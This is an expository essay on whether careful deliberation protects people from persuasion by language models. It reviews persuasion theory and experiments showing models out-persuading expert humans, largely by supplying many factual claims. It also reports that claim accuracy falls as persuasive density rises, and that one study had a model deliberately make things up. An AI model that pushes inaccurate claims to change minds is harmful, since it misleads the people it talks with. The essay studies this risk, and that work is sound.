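# Does Careful Deliberation Protect People from Persuasion by Language Models?

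## What it would mean for deliberation to protect people

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week. Language models have weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, shifted their views on government policy and raised money for charity. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that the models were more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers.

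People are often advised to slow down and think about the arguments when dealing with a skilled persuader, on the assumption that careful thought, or deliberation, protects them. Deliberation might protect them, make no difference, or make them easier to persuade. The answer depends partly on what counts as protection.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deliberation

Persuasion is changing what someone believes, favours or does by communicating with them. This includes a doctor explaining a test result as well as a swindler making one up. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other evidence they can trust. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses, such as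 a tendency to fear losses more than they value equal gains.

Persuasion by good reasons is not in itself a harm. Suppose a woman learns from a chatbot that two of her medicines interact badly, and she stops taking them together. The chatbot has changed her mind, and she is better off. The usual ethical defence of this kind of influence is that it treats people as capable of reasoning, an argument El-Sayed and colleagues take from medical ethics. Simon (2026) similarly says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasion offers reasons people can inspect and reject.

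Some influence by models seems to be good. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six leading models. Opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in earlier Deliberative Polls, in which a representative sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issue. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the process was similar, but a defence that stopped people from changing their minds at all would have prevented these shifts too.

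Persuasion can have a bad outcome even when the process is sound and the reasons are honest. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone follows good advice to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

The boundary between honest persuasion and manipulation is also hard to draw. Philosophers have tried defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery and as pressure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) finds counterexamples to each definition. Nagging and guilt trips, for instance, seem manipulative even though the target usually knows what is going on. The philosopher Claudia Mills described manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. Such cases are the most troublesome for deliberation because, while a person can recognize a guilt trip, a disguised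 bad argument looks like a good one. The encyclopedia adds that people may also manipulate with accurate information, by choosing which information to present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the distinction between persuasion and manipulation contentious in practice.

Deliberation is effortful thought about the content of a message, which persuasion researchers call elaboration. It differs from suspicion, because someone who refuses to listen to a chatbot is not deliberating about its arguments. It also differs from expertise, because how hard people think about a message doesn't depend only on how much they know. People who deliberate may counterargue, which means producing objections, silently or aloud, as they receive the message, but they may just as well produce thoughts in its favour.

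### How experiments measure persuasion

Most of the experiments follow the same pattern. In the policy studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, people first rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them a conversation partner, and the two exchanged typed messages, usually for about 14 minutes. Afterwards, people rated their agreement again. The control group talked with a chatbot about a neutral topic outside politics.

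The effect is the gap between the two groups at the end:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at an average of 50. The group that talked with the persuader finishes at 64 and the control group at 52. The first group rose 14 points, but 2 of those would have happened anyway, so the persuader's effect is 12 points. This subtraction works because people were assigned to the groups at random. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a large gap at the end must come from the conversations.

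Typical effects are around 10 points. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, and models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average. Simon compares a shift of about 10 points to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it. But an average effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved 12 points, or that one person in five moved 60 and the rest didn't move.

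Without a control group, researchers can't tell how much of a before-and-after change came from the persuader. People may reconsider because someone asked them twice, or they may guess what the researchers want. Answers can also change through regression to the mean: extreme answers tend to be followed by milder ones, whatever happens in between, because the first answers were extreme partly by chance.

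In a Hong Kong experiment, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts on a nine-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Regression to the mean would push ratings in the same directions without a chatbot, so the researchers also held control conversations on non-moral topics, where ratings stayed flat on average. A flat average does not fully rule out regression to the mean, because high ratings could fall while low ones rise, but Teng and colleagues report further checks against it.

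Whether a result is statistically significant sometimes depends on whether it is compared with a control group. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions grew more spread out after people talked with a model. The increase was statistically significant when measured from before to after the conversation, but not when compared with the change in a control group that had chatted about travel (p = 0.07).

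The right comparison depends on the question. *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, included a version in which the model supplied facts and counterarguments but had no instruction to persuade. It reports that belief fell by 11.6 points in this group. Testing whether the instruction to persuade matters requires comparing this drop with the one in the ordinary persuasive version. The two differed by about half a point, with a margin of roughly four points either way.

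Effects from different studies are not always comparable either, because control groups differ. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) gave its control group information cards that favoured one side. Its effects therefore measure what a conversation adds to slanted reading, which is a harder test than a comparison with a chat about travel.

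Even with a good control group, some of the measured effect may not be persuasion. Unlike people who chatted about something else, people who have just heard 14 minutes of argument for a policy can guess which answer would please the researchers. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still above zero. Politeness towards a researcher is unlikely to last that long, so some of the original effect was real persuasion, but it is unclear how much of the lost 11 points was.

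Shifts in agreement also do not translate directly into action or into ordinary life. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 experimental conditions and found no correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on behaviour, such as signing a petition. A field experiment, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), found that one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income had a sizeable effect. Eight weeks of covert persuasion on the same subject would have changed an estimated 1 percent of votes, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The measured shifts in agreement show what a persuader can do to people who have agreed to pay attention, and those are also the people who have the chance to deliberate.

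### Resistance and discernment

Suppose a model argues for true claims in some conversations and false claims in others. When people have no defence, it moves them 12 points towards the true claims and 12 points towards the false ones. Researchers try two defences. With the first, the model moves people 6 points towards true claims and 6 towards false ones. With the second, it moves them 12 points towards true claims and 6 towards false ones.

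The first defence gives resistance, meaning that people move less whether or not the message is true. The second gives discernment, meaning that people move less towards false or badly supported claims than towards true or well-supported ones. The second defence therefore creates a truth advantage of 6 points, so the model is now 6 points more persuasive when it argues for something true than when it argues for something false.

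Both defences halve the damage from false claims, so an experiment that tests only false claims would score them as equal. Their value depends on what people hear. Count each point towards a true claim as a gain and each point towards a false claim as an equal loss:

| | Towards true claims | Towards false claims | Average gain if 80% of conversations argue for true claims | Average gain if 20% do |
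|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 12 | 12 | +7.2 | −7.2 |
| Resistance | 6 | 6 | +3.6 | −3.6 |
| Discernment | 12 | 6 | +8.4 | −2.4 |

Resistance helps people if they meet more liars than honest informants, and hurts them if they meet fewer. Discernment does better than resistance whenever some informants are honest, and better than no defence whenever some are liars. In the table, a false belief does as much harm as a true one does good, but real harms and benefits are rarely so equal. One false belief about a medicine can do more harm than ten true ones do good, and then resistance does better than it does in the table.

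Testing discernment also takes roughly four times as many people as testing resistance to the same precision. A resistance test needs two groups, one with the defence and one without. A discernment test needs four, because each of those groups must be split between true and false claims. Its result is a difference between two differences, which carries more random error, so each group must also be about twice as large. This may be one reason researchers so often report resistance alone.

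This distinction has already mattered for a real defence. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) taught people how language models work and then exposed them to persuasion by one. The training made people less likely to go along with a fraudulent request for money, but also less likely to go along with an appeal for charity. They describe this as a possible limitation and argue that defences need to build discernment as well as resistance.

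### The argument for protection, and its rival

The case that deliberation protects people rests on four premises:

1. Careful people judge a message by its reasons.
2. They can examine those reasons during a conversation with a model.
3. Misleading reasons look worse than sound ones when someone examines them.
4. Whoever finds the fault moves less.

If all four hold, deliberation should produce discernment, which is a stronger prediction than "careful people are harder to persuade". A careful person who examines a sound argument finds no fault in it, so she has good reason to change her view. She might well change it more than someone who was not listening.

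The argument is intuitive and has some evidence behind it. In experiments where a model argued for wrong answers, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people were swayed less if they scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys and engages in effortful thinking. A similar idea is part of how researchers define honest influence. Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as succeeding only when the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, but this definition leaves open how well that scrutiny detects bad evidence.

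Each premise can fail separately. The second is doubtful if the model writes faster than people can think. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models' replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, which may have left listeners little chance to counterargue. The third is doubtful if false claims come in the same confident prose as true ones. Listeners in those studies were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). But many of them may not have been examining the claims, so this finding doesn't show how much careful listeners could have detected. The fourth premise fails for anyone who spots one bad claim, discounts it, and is still persuaded by the others.

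The rival view is that deliberation helps a persuader with strong-looking arguments, because arguments only work on people who take them in. Psychologists distinguish a central route to persuasion, where people change their minds by thinking about the arguments, from a peripheral route, where they respond to cues such as the speaker's status or the message's length. Deliberation puts people on the central route, where strong-looking arguments can persuade them.

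Suppose a chatbot argues that bus lanes ruin shops and accurately cites six streets where sales fell after the lanes went in. A distracted reader remembers almost nothing and barely changes her view. A careful reader considers whether the figures support the conclusion, decides that they do, and changes her view a lot. The careful reader did what the first premise describes and had all the time the second requires, but she couldn't tell from the text that the chatbot had left out thirty streets where sales rose.

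The two views describe the careful person in the same way and differ mainly over the third premise. Both imply that careful people should change their opinions at least as much as careless ones when a claim is true and well argued, so only false or one-sided claims can distinguish the views. For those claims, the protective argument implies that careful people change their opinions less, while its rival implies that they change them as much or more whenever the case looks strong. Both could be right about different persuaders, since deliberation could work well against a clumsy falsehood and badly against a polished one.

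## Central-route processing and the strength of arguments

A central premise of the Elaboration Likelihood Model, the best-known psychological theory of persuasion, is that careful people judge a message by its reasons. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the model from the late 1970s, and its name refers to how likely someone is to think hard about a message. But the model also predicts that careful thought makes people easier to persuade whenever the arguments seem good.

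### How the model works

Suppose a university is considering making students pass a comprehensive exam in their main subject before they can graduate, and a student hears a recording in favour of the rule. How much she thinks about the arguments depends on her motivation and ability to do so. She is more motivated if the rule would apply to her, if she alone is responsible for judging the proposal, or if she enjoys thinking. She is less able to think the arguments through if she is distracted or knows too little to follow them.

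If she has enough motivation and ability, she takes the central route and thinks about the arguments for herself. She might think that the exam would impress employers, or that it would ruin her last spring at university. According to the model, she moves towards the proposal if her thoughts are mostly favourable, but if they are mostly unfavourable she stays where she was or even moves away from it, a shift psychologists call a boomerang effect. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes people on this route as, in effect, persuading themselves.

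A person who lacks the motivation or ability to think carefully about an argument takes the peripheral route and relies on cues. She may decide that a professor probably knows best, or that a speaker with many arguments must have a point. Her mood can also act as a cue. If no cue appeals to her, she keeps her old opinion. The central and peripheral routes are the ends of a scale, and most people are somewhere in between.

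Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model, at about the same time. Its systematic processing is much like the central route, while heuristic processing means applying a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right". The model puts more emphasis on the two working together, so a careful reader may weigh the arguments and still give the author some credit for being an expert. In Chaiken's (1980) experiment, people with a lot at stake changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and it made no difference whether they liked the speaker. People with little at stake changed their opinions more when they liked the speaker, and the number of arguments made no difference.

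The main prediction of Petty and Cacioppo's model is about how thought and the strength of the arguments combine:

| | Little thought | Much thought |
|---|---|---|
| Weak arguments | Some persuasion, if the cues are good | Little persuasion, or a boomerang |
| Strong arguments | Some persuasion, if the cues are good | The most persuasion |

When people think more carefully, weak arguments persuade them less because they notice the flaws, and strong arguments persuade them more because they notice the merits. The view that deliberation protects people describes what happens with weak arguments, and the rival view describes what happens with strong ones.

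### Experiments on distraction and personal relevance

One way to test the prediction is to distract people, which makes them less able to think about the message but leaves the message itself unchanged. Petty, Wells and Brock (1976) played students a recording that argued for a 20 percent rise in tuition fees. While they listened, the students had to note where an X flashed on a screen, and the researchers varied how often it flashed. Some students heard arguments that were easy to rebut, and others heard ones that were hard to rebut.

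Distraction made the easily rebutted message more persuasive and the other message less persuasive, apparently because distracted students couldn't object to the bad arguments or appreciate the good ones. This result conflicts with effort justification, one explanation of distraction at the time, which held that people who struggle to take in a message come to value it more. If that were right, distraction should have made both messages more persuasive, whether their arguments were strong or weak.

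Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, varied motivation. They told 145 students at the University of Missouri that the university was reviewing its policies and wanted help rating the broadcast quality of some recorded policy statements. Every student then heard a recording in favour of comprehensive exams. Half had read that any changes would take effect the following year, when they might have to sit the exam themselves, and the other half that changes would take effect in ten years.

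The researchers also varied the source and the arguments. Students learned that the recording was based on a report by either a class at a local high school or a commission under a Princeton professor. The recording gave either eight strong arguments or eight weak ones. The strong arguments used data, such as the claim that these exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak ones relied more on opinion and anecdote, such as the story of a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. Petty and colleagues used eight arguments in both versions because they thought someone in Chaiken's study could have noticed that six arguments are more than two without thinking about the content at all.

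The results below are students' average attitudes to the exam, in units of roughly one standard deviation. A comparison group of 18 students who heard no recording averaged −0.18.

| | Exam in ten years | Exam next year |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments, expert commission | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Strong arguments, school class | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Weak arguments, expert commission | 0.25 | −0.38 |
| Weak arguments, school class | −0.64 | −0.58 |

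Averaged over the two sources, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 0.3 when the exam was ten years away and by about 1.1 when it was a year away. The source mattered less when the exam was closer. The commission beat the school class by about 0.7 among students who would never sit the exam, but by only 0.1 among those who might. These results are good support for the premise that people who think about a message judge it by its reasons.

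When the prestigious commission offered weak arguments, students with nothing at stake scored 0.25 and students with something at stake scored −0.38. When the school class offered strong arguments, the scores were −0.12 and 0.61. Thinking therefore seems to have protected students from weak arguments, even from a prestigious source, and to have made them more open to strong ones by about as much. With only about 18 students in each of the eight groups, neither difference was statistically significant by itself, though the overall interaction between personal stakes and argument strength was (p < 0.02).

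The students' agreement seems to have depended on how they evaluated the arguments, not on how many they remembered. Students who might have to sit the exam recalled no more of the arguments than the others, and the number of arguments a student recalled was almost unrelated to how much the student agreed. Strong arguments also made the speaker look better. On an 11-point scale, students who heard them rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6, against 4.9 among students who heard the weak ones. Ratings for the Princeton commission and the school class differed by only 1.1 points. A persuader with good arguments can apparently do without credentials, because listeners will infer from the arguments that the persuader is qualified.

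### Larger and later tests

A single experiment with 145 students is weak evidence, but many others followed. According to Simply Psychology, a 2015 meta-analysis by Carpenter pooled 134 effects and broadly confirmed the prediction that argument strength matters more when people think more.

In a classic 1983 study, Cacioppo, Petty and Morris found that students who scored high on need for cognition distinguished more sharply between strong and weak arguments for a comprehensive exam than students who scored low. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this, with 2,365 people in 2016. People again found the strong arguments more compelling, but need for cognition made no detectable difference. The difference between strong and weak arguments accounted for about 3 percent of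 the variation in people's ratings, compared with 59 percent in 1983.

Luttrell, Petty and Xu suspected that the 2016 attempt failed because of its procedure, and they found the original pattern when they used a revised one. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, then tried the revised procedure at nine sites with 1,219 people. The pattern appeared again, but the effect was much smaller, accounting for about 2 percent of the variation that other factors left unexplained. Ebersole and colleagues could not confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the old one, so the reason for the 2016 failure remains unclear.

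The effect is probably real but modest, at least when researchers compare people who say they enjoy thinking with people who say they don't. That comparison is likely a weaker test than varying distraction or personal relevance, since someone who enjoys thinking may still not bother to think about a proposed exam.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. *Does negative marriage discourse on social media deter marriage*, a survey of Weibo users in urban China, found that the quality of arguments against marriage was more strongly related to people's attitudes when the subject was personally relevant. The difference was small, and personal relevance strengthened the influence of the source's credibility by about the same amount, whereas in the 1981 experiment it had made the source matter less. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't establish what caused what. But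 people with a lot at stake may well care about who is speaking as well as the reasons given, and that isn't obviously a mistake. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) go further and argue that there is a single route to persuasion, in which a source's expertise and an argument both serve as evidence for a conclusion.

### Lasting change and biased thinking

The model also predicts that opinions formed by the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more reliably. Someone who has thought an argument through has connected it with her other beliefs and can reconstruct it later, while someone who trusted the professor has little reason to keep her opinion once she forgets the professor. Petty and colleagues cite an earlier review that found this pattern for durability and behaviour, but their own experiment measured attitudes only once, straight after the recording.

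Durability is an advantage only if the opinion is right. A false belief that someone reached carefully will be as hard for a doctor to correct as a sound one is for a swindler to dislodge.

In the British policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the language models' effect had faded by the follow-up months later. Under this theory, such a large drop might suggest that people had not thought very deeply about the arguments. This is weak evidence, though, because the theory predicts only that centrally formed opinions outlast peripheral ones, not how long either should last.

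People can also think hard about an argument without thinking about it fairly. First Look's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, an outline for teachers of communication theory, distinguishes objective elaboration, in which people judge arguments on their merits, from biased elaboration, in which their thinking favors a view they already hold. A landlord might read every line of a long case for rent control carefully, but look only for objections and end up more opposed than before.

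Dwelling on an issue can make people's attitudes more extreme even if they hear no message about it, so when Petty and colleagues surveyed their comparison group, they placed the question about exams among several other campus issues.

Biased elaboration protects people against falsehoods they would rather not believe, but it protects them equally well against unwelcome truths and not at all against falsehoods that suit them. It makes them resist one side of an argument, with little regard to whether that side is right.

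Theorists generally expect people to think more fairly when the outcome affects them, because they have a reason to want the right answer. The dissertation *The effects of involvement, argument strength, and topic knowledge on persuasion* argues that this holds only when people have few existing ideas about the topic, and its two experiments found some support for unbiased thinking. If the argument is right, people deliberate most fairly about unfamiliar subjects, where they are also least likely to recognize a false claim.

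### What makes an argument strong

The biggest obstacle to using this research to defend deliberation is how researchers decide which arguments are strong. Petty and colleagues used a pretest, putting arguments that mostly provoked favourable thoughts in the strong message and those that mostly provoked counterarguments in the weak one. A "strong" argument is therefore roughly one that convinces students who consider it.

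An argument with an invented statistic could pass that test. The students in the experiment sat in separate cubicles with headphones on and could not check whether exams had improved test scores anywhere. The strong arguments that careful students preferred were therefore the ones other students had found convincing. The experiment did not test whether careful students also prefer true arguments.

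*The effects of structural and grammatical variables on persuasion* also criticizes work on the model for using argument quality as a convenient tool without a theory of why some arguments persuade better than others. *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model* reports an experiment suggesting that the strong and weak arguments in these studies differed in valence as well as strength. Strength here means how well an argument supports the claim that something will happen, and valence means how desirable that thing is.

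Suppose one speaker argues that the exam will raise graduates' salaries, another argues that it will please the university's accountants, and neither offers evidence. The first argument will still provoke more favourable thoughts, and it would probably do better in a pretest. A student who prefers it has noticed which outcome she would like, but she hasn't found a difference in how well the speakers support their claims. Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, varied strength and valence separately and found that arguments promising more desirable consequences were more persuasive. Some of what looks like careful evaluation in the older experiments may therefore have been students judging how much they would benefit.

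Defenders of the model can reasonably reply that Petty and Cacioppo did not need a theory of sound reasoning, because they were trying to explain when people think about a message and what happens when they do. They used strong and weak arguments to detect thought, since people who react differently to the two must have considered the content.

The method isn't circular either. A pretest can show that students like one set of arguments better when they think about them, but it can't guarantee that an earlier exam date will widen the gap or that a flashing X will narrow it. The prediction can fail, as it did in 2016. It also isn't clear what standard researchers should use instead, and *A First Look* points out that there is no absolute standard for a cogent argument.

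This reply is enough to defend the theory, but not to show that deliberation protects people from false claims. That would also require that examining arguments makes people more likely to reach correct opinions. Petty and colleagues assume this when they suggest that people think harder about important issues because they want correct opinions. The assumption is reasonable where true claims usually come with better arguments than false ones, but the experiments didn't test it, because they varied how convincing the arguments were and not whether they were true.

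### A persuader whose arguments look strong

If a persuader can produce strong-looking arguments for either side of a question, the theory implies that it benefits from getting people to think about them. It would therefore help to explain why the issue matters to the listener personally, go at her pace, repeat the difficult points and invite her to test each argument herself. These tactics increase her motivation or ability to think, so they would be bad tactics for a persuader whose arguments look weak when examined.

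Encouraging people to think about a message does not always help them do so. Petty and colleagues describe another experiment in which rhetorical questions made people think more about a message when they had little at stake, but disrupted their thinking when they had a lot at stake. A persuader whose arguments seem strong should therefore prompt only those listeners who are not already paying attention.

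A listener who follows the usual advice to slow down and consider the arguments is then doing what this persuader would want. If she accepts a false claim because it looks well supported, the theory predicts that she will be harder to talk out of it than a careless listener. The theory does not imply that false arguments usually look weaker than true ones. Whether they do depends on the persuader, and with language models it depends largely on the evidence they supply.

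## Why language models persuade: the evidence they supply

Experiments suggest that language models persuade through the facts and arguments they supply. The most natural explanation is the central route to persuasion, in which people weigh what they are told, but the experiments don't establish this because a long list of facts can also impress someone who has barely thought about it.

### Models against expert persuaders

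Hackenburg and colleagues compared language models with people who were unusually good at persuasion, in four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. Three of the experiments were about British policy. The skilled persuaders were 87 of the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The researchers also recruited 132 ordinary online workers as persuaders for comparison.

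The experts had several advantages. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everyone argued for, had three weeks' notice, and spent about eight paid hours on research. The best persuader in each expert group won £1,000. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a person or a model.

The models still won. The table gives each group's effect in points and the models' lead over that group.

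| Human persuaders | Their effect | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In the first two experiments, no human persuader's estimated effect exceeded the models' average. Among listeners who began opposed to a policy, 48 percent ended up supporting it after talking with a model, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking with a person, depending on the group.

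Hackenburg and colleagues then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the models. They gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards the debaters wrote longer messages with 54 percent more checkable factual claims. They gained only about one point, which could easily have been chance, and the models still led them by 4.1 points.

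The other change limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Debaters took a minute and a half per reply and wrote 54 words, less than a fifth of what the models normally wrote. Under these limits, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way. The models and their general instruction to persuade by giving information were unchanged, and their conversations ran for about as many turns as before. So their advantage over the best humans seems to come from how much they can write and how quickly, not from any special skill with words.

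Listeners rated the restricted models about 12 points lower for the strength of their arguments and for how much they taught. Ratings for enjoyment and for feeling understood fell about half as much, and the restricted models seemed more human. The number of checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a difference in persuasiveness between models and people.

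The fit is striking, but it is based on 13 averages, and the groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on facts were not clearly more persuasive than those who had relied on stories, shared values or careful listening.

In the fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model by about 21 pence. When the researchers offered people a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

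This result is harder to explain by facts alone. Listeners rated the model above the canvassers on all seven possible reasons for giving, including emotional ones, and the largest difference was in how much it had helped them form a plan to give. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that in earlier work on political action, conversations packed with information did relatively badly. Supplying evidence may be better at changing opinions than at getting people to act.

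### What makes some models more persuasive than others

If models persuade by supplying evidence, changes that make them supply more of it should make them more persuasive. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with 19 models, the newest from spring 2025, and 707 political issues. They also rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, using a model they validated against professional fact-checkers.

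Post-training, which is any training a model gets after its initial learning from large amounts of text, produced the biggest gains, raising persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training had effects of 8.6 and 11.8 points. For their own post-training, the researchers trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a listener's opinion. They then had the persuader draft at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. For models whose weights anyone can download, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3.

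Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, instead of simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible, raised its effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, or by 27 percent. Some methods that psychologists have promoted did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the listener's experiences and shares their own. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than half a point.

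The changes that worked best also tended to increase what Hackenburg and colleagues call information density, the number of checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in density explained 44 percent of the variability in persuasion across all conditions, and 75 percent among models post-trained by their developers.

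Accuracy fell as the density of claims rose. Overall, 81 percent of claims were accurate, but when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy dropped from 78 to 62 percent. GPT-4.5's dropped from 70 to 56 percent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 percent in another. The researchers estimated that a model with every persuasive feature would shift people's attitudes by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

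The inaccuracy looks more like a side effect of the persuasion than a source of it. When the researchers explicitly told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive, and across all conditions false claims did not add to persuasion once the total number of claims was held constant. Perhaps a model runs short of good claims when it has to produce 25 instead of ten. Still, a developer who rewards a model for changing minds could unintentionally make it less truthful.

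Asking for facts does not make every model more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction in an American experiment about the minimum wage and about college tuition for illegal immigrants. On average across four models, the instruction made no clear difference. It increased the effects of Claude, Gemini and Grok by no more than 2 percentage points, but cut GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people who took its side from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. This casts doubt on the idea that anyone can make a model more persuasive by asking for evidence. It casts less doubt on the idea that evidence persuades, since a model may follow the instruction badly or may already supply plenty of evidence without it.

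### Taking the evidence away

Counting claims can't show what causes the persuasion, because conversations with more claims are also longer, more detailed and perhaps better argued. *Just the Facts* reports a more direct test, which changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Each of 1,290 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model then argued against it. In the ordinary version, belief fell by 10.9 points from about 80.

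In one variant, the researchers told the model to persuade without using evidence or reasoning, although it could still say that the theory was false. The model used analogies, stories and appeals to emotion, and often asked people to think about those the events had hurt, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation on average, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. Persuasion may not account for all of that drop, because in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who had only chatted about a topic such as cats and dogs.

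None of the other changes, including presenting the conversation as a debate, clearly weakened the effect. According to *Just the Facts*, researchers studying elections in Canada and Poland also found that models were much less persuasive when they could not use factual claims.

This is the best evidence that the content of the message matters. It doesn't isolate the effect of facts, because the instruction also removed sources, precision and logical argument. Arguing with a model that gives no reasons is also unusual, and its appeals to feeling may have put some people off. But if persuasion depended mainly on warmth or fluent writing, the instruction should have reduced it less than it did.

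The second experiment, with 903 people, tested how much the conversation itself contributes. Some people talked with the model, while others read a single message it wrote in response to their stated reasons for belief. The conversation reduced belief by 14.6 points and the message by 11.8. After adjusting for the control group and for how strongly people believed at the start, the researchers estimated that the message had 79 percent of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range from 58 to 101 percent.

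Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation mattered somewhat more on British policy. A 200-word message from a model moved people 6 to 7 points, and a conversation moved them about 3 points further. In both cases, though, most of the effect remained when the model had no chance to build rapport or wear down objections. People who read a single message still changed their minds, even though they could go at their own pace and reread anything they doubted.

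### Logical messages and thoughtful listeners

Models also rely on arguments when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users who wanted information or advice, starting from questions on Reddit. They compared the models' replies with the most popular human answers to the same questions.

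Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 percent of the models' replies and 22.6 percent of the human ones. The human replies appealed more often to negative emotions, such as fear, and to the experiences of non-experts. The pattern was different for mental health, where 53 percent of the models' replies contained encouragement. When the researchers did tell the models to persuade, logical appeals became even more common, and prompts for the user to reflect fell from about 21 percent of replies to less than 4 percent.

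The central and peripheral routes describe how a listener processes a message, but the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues measured only what the messages contained. That isn't enough to establish their conclusion that models favour the central route and people the peripheral one. Someone who sees a paragraph of statistics and simply assumes it is well researched has responded to a cue, however logical the paragraph is. Nobody could have studied a listener's thinking in the audit, because a model also played the part of the user.

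In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues more carefully for a similar conclusion. He says the experiments are good news for human rationality, because they show that models persuade by the ordinary means of "citing evidence and making arguments", while clever psychological techniques work less well. He also expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable. But his optimism requires people to give good evidence more weight than bad evidence, not just to find evidence persuasive.

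### Do people weigh the facts or count them?

A larger number of claims could persuade in several ways. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that each claim may add a little to the case, or that more claims may raise the chance that a listener hears the one that convinces them. Both explanations would fit the central route. They also suggest that people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, which would be a peripheral cue. There may also be too many claims for a listener to check or answer. In the American experiments by Chen and colleagues, the typical listener typed 68 words in a conversation where the chatbot wrote more than 600.

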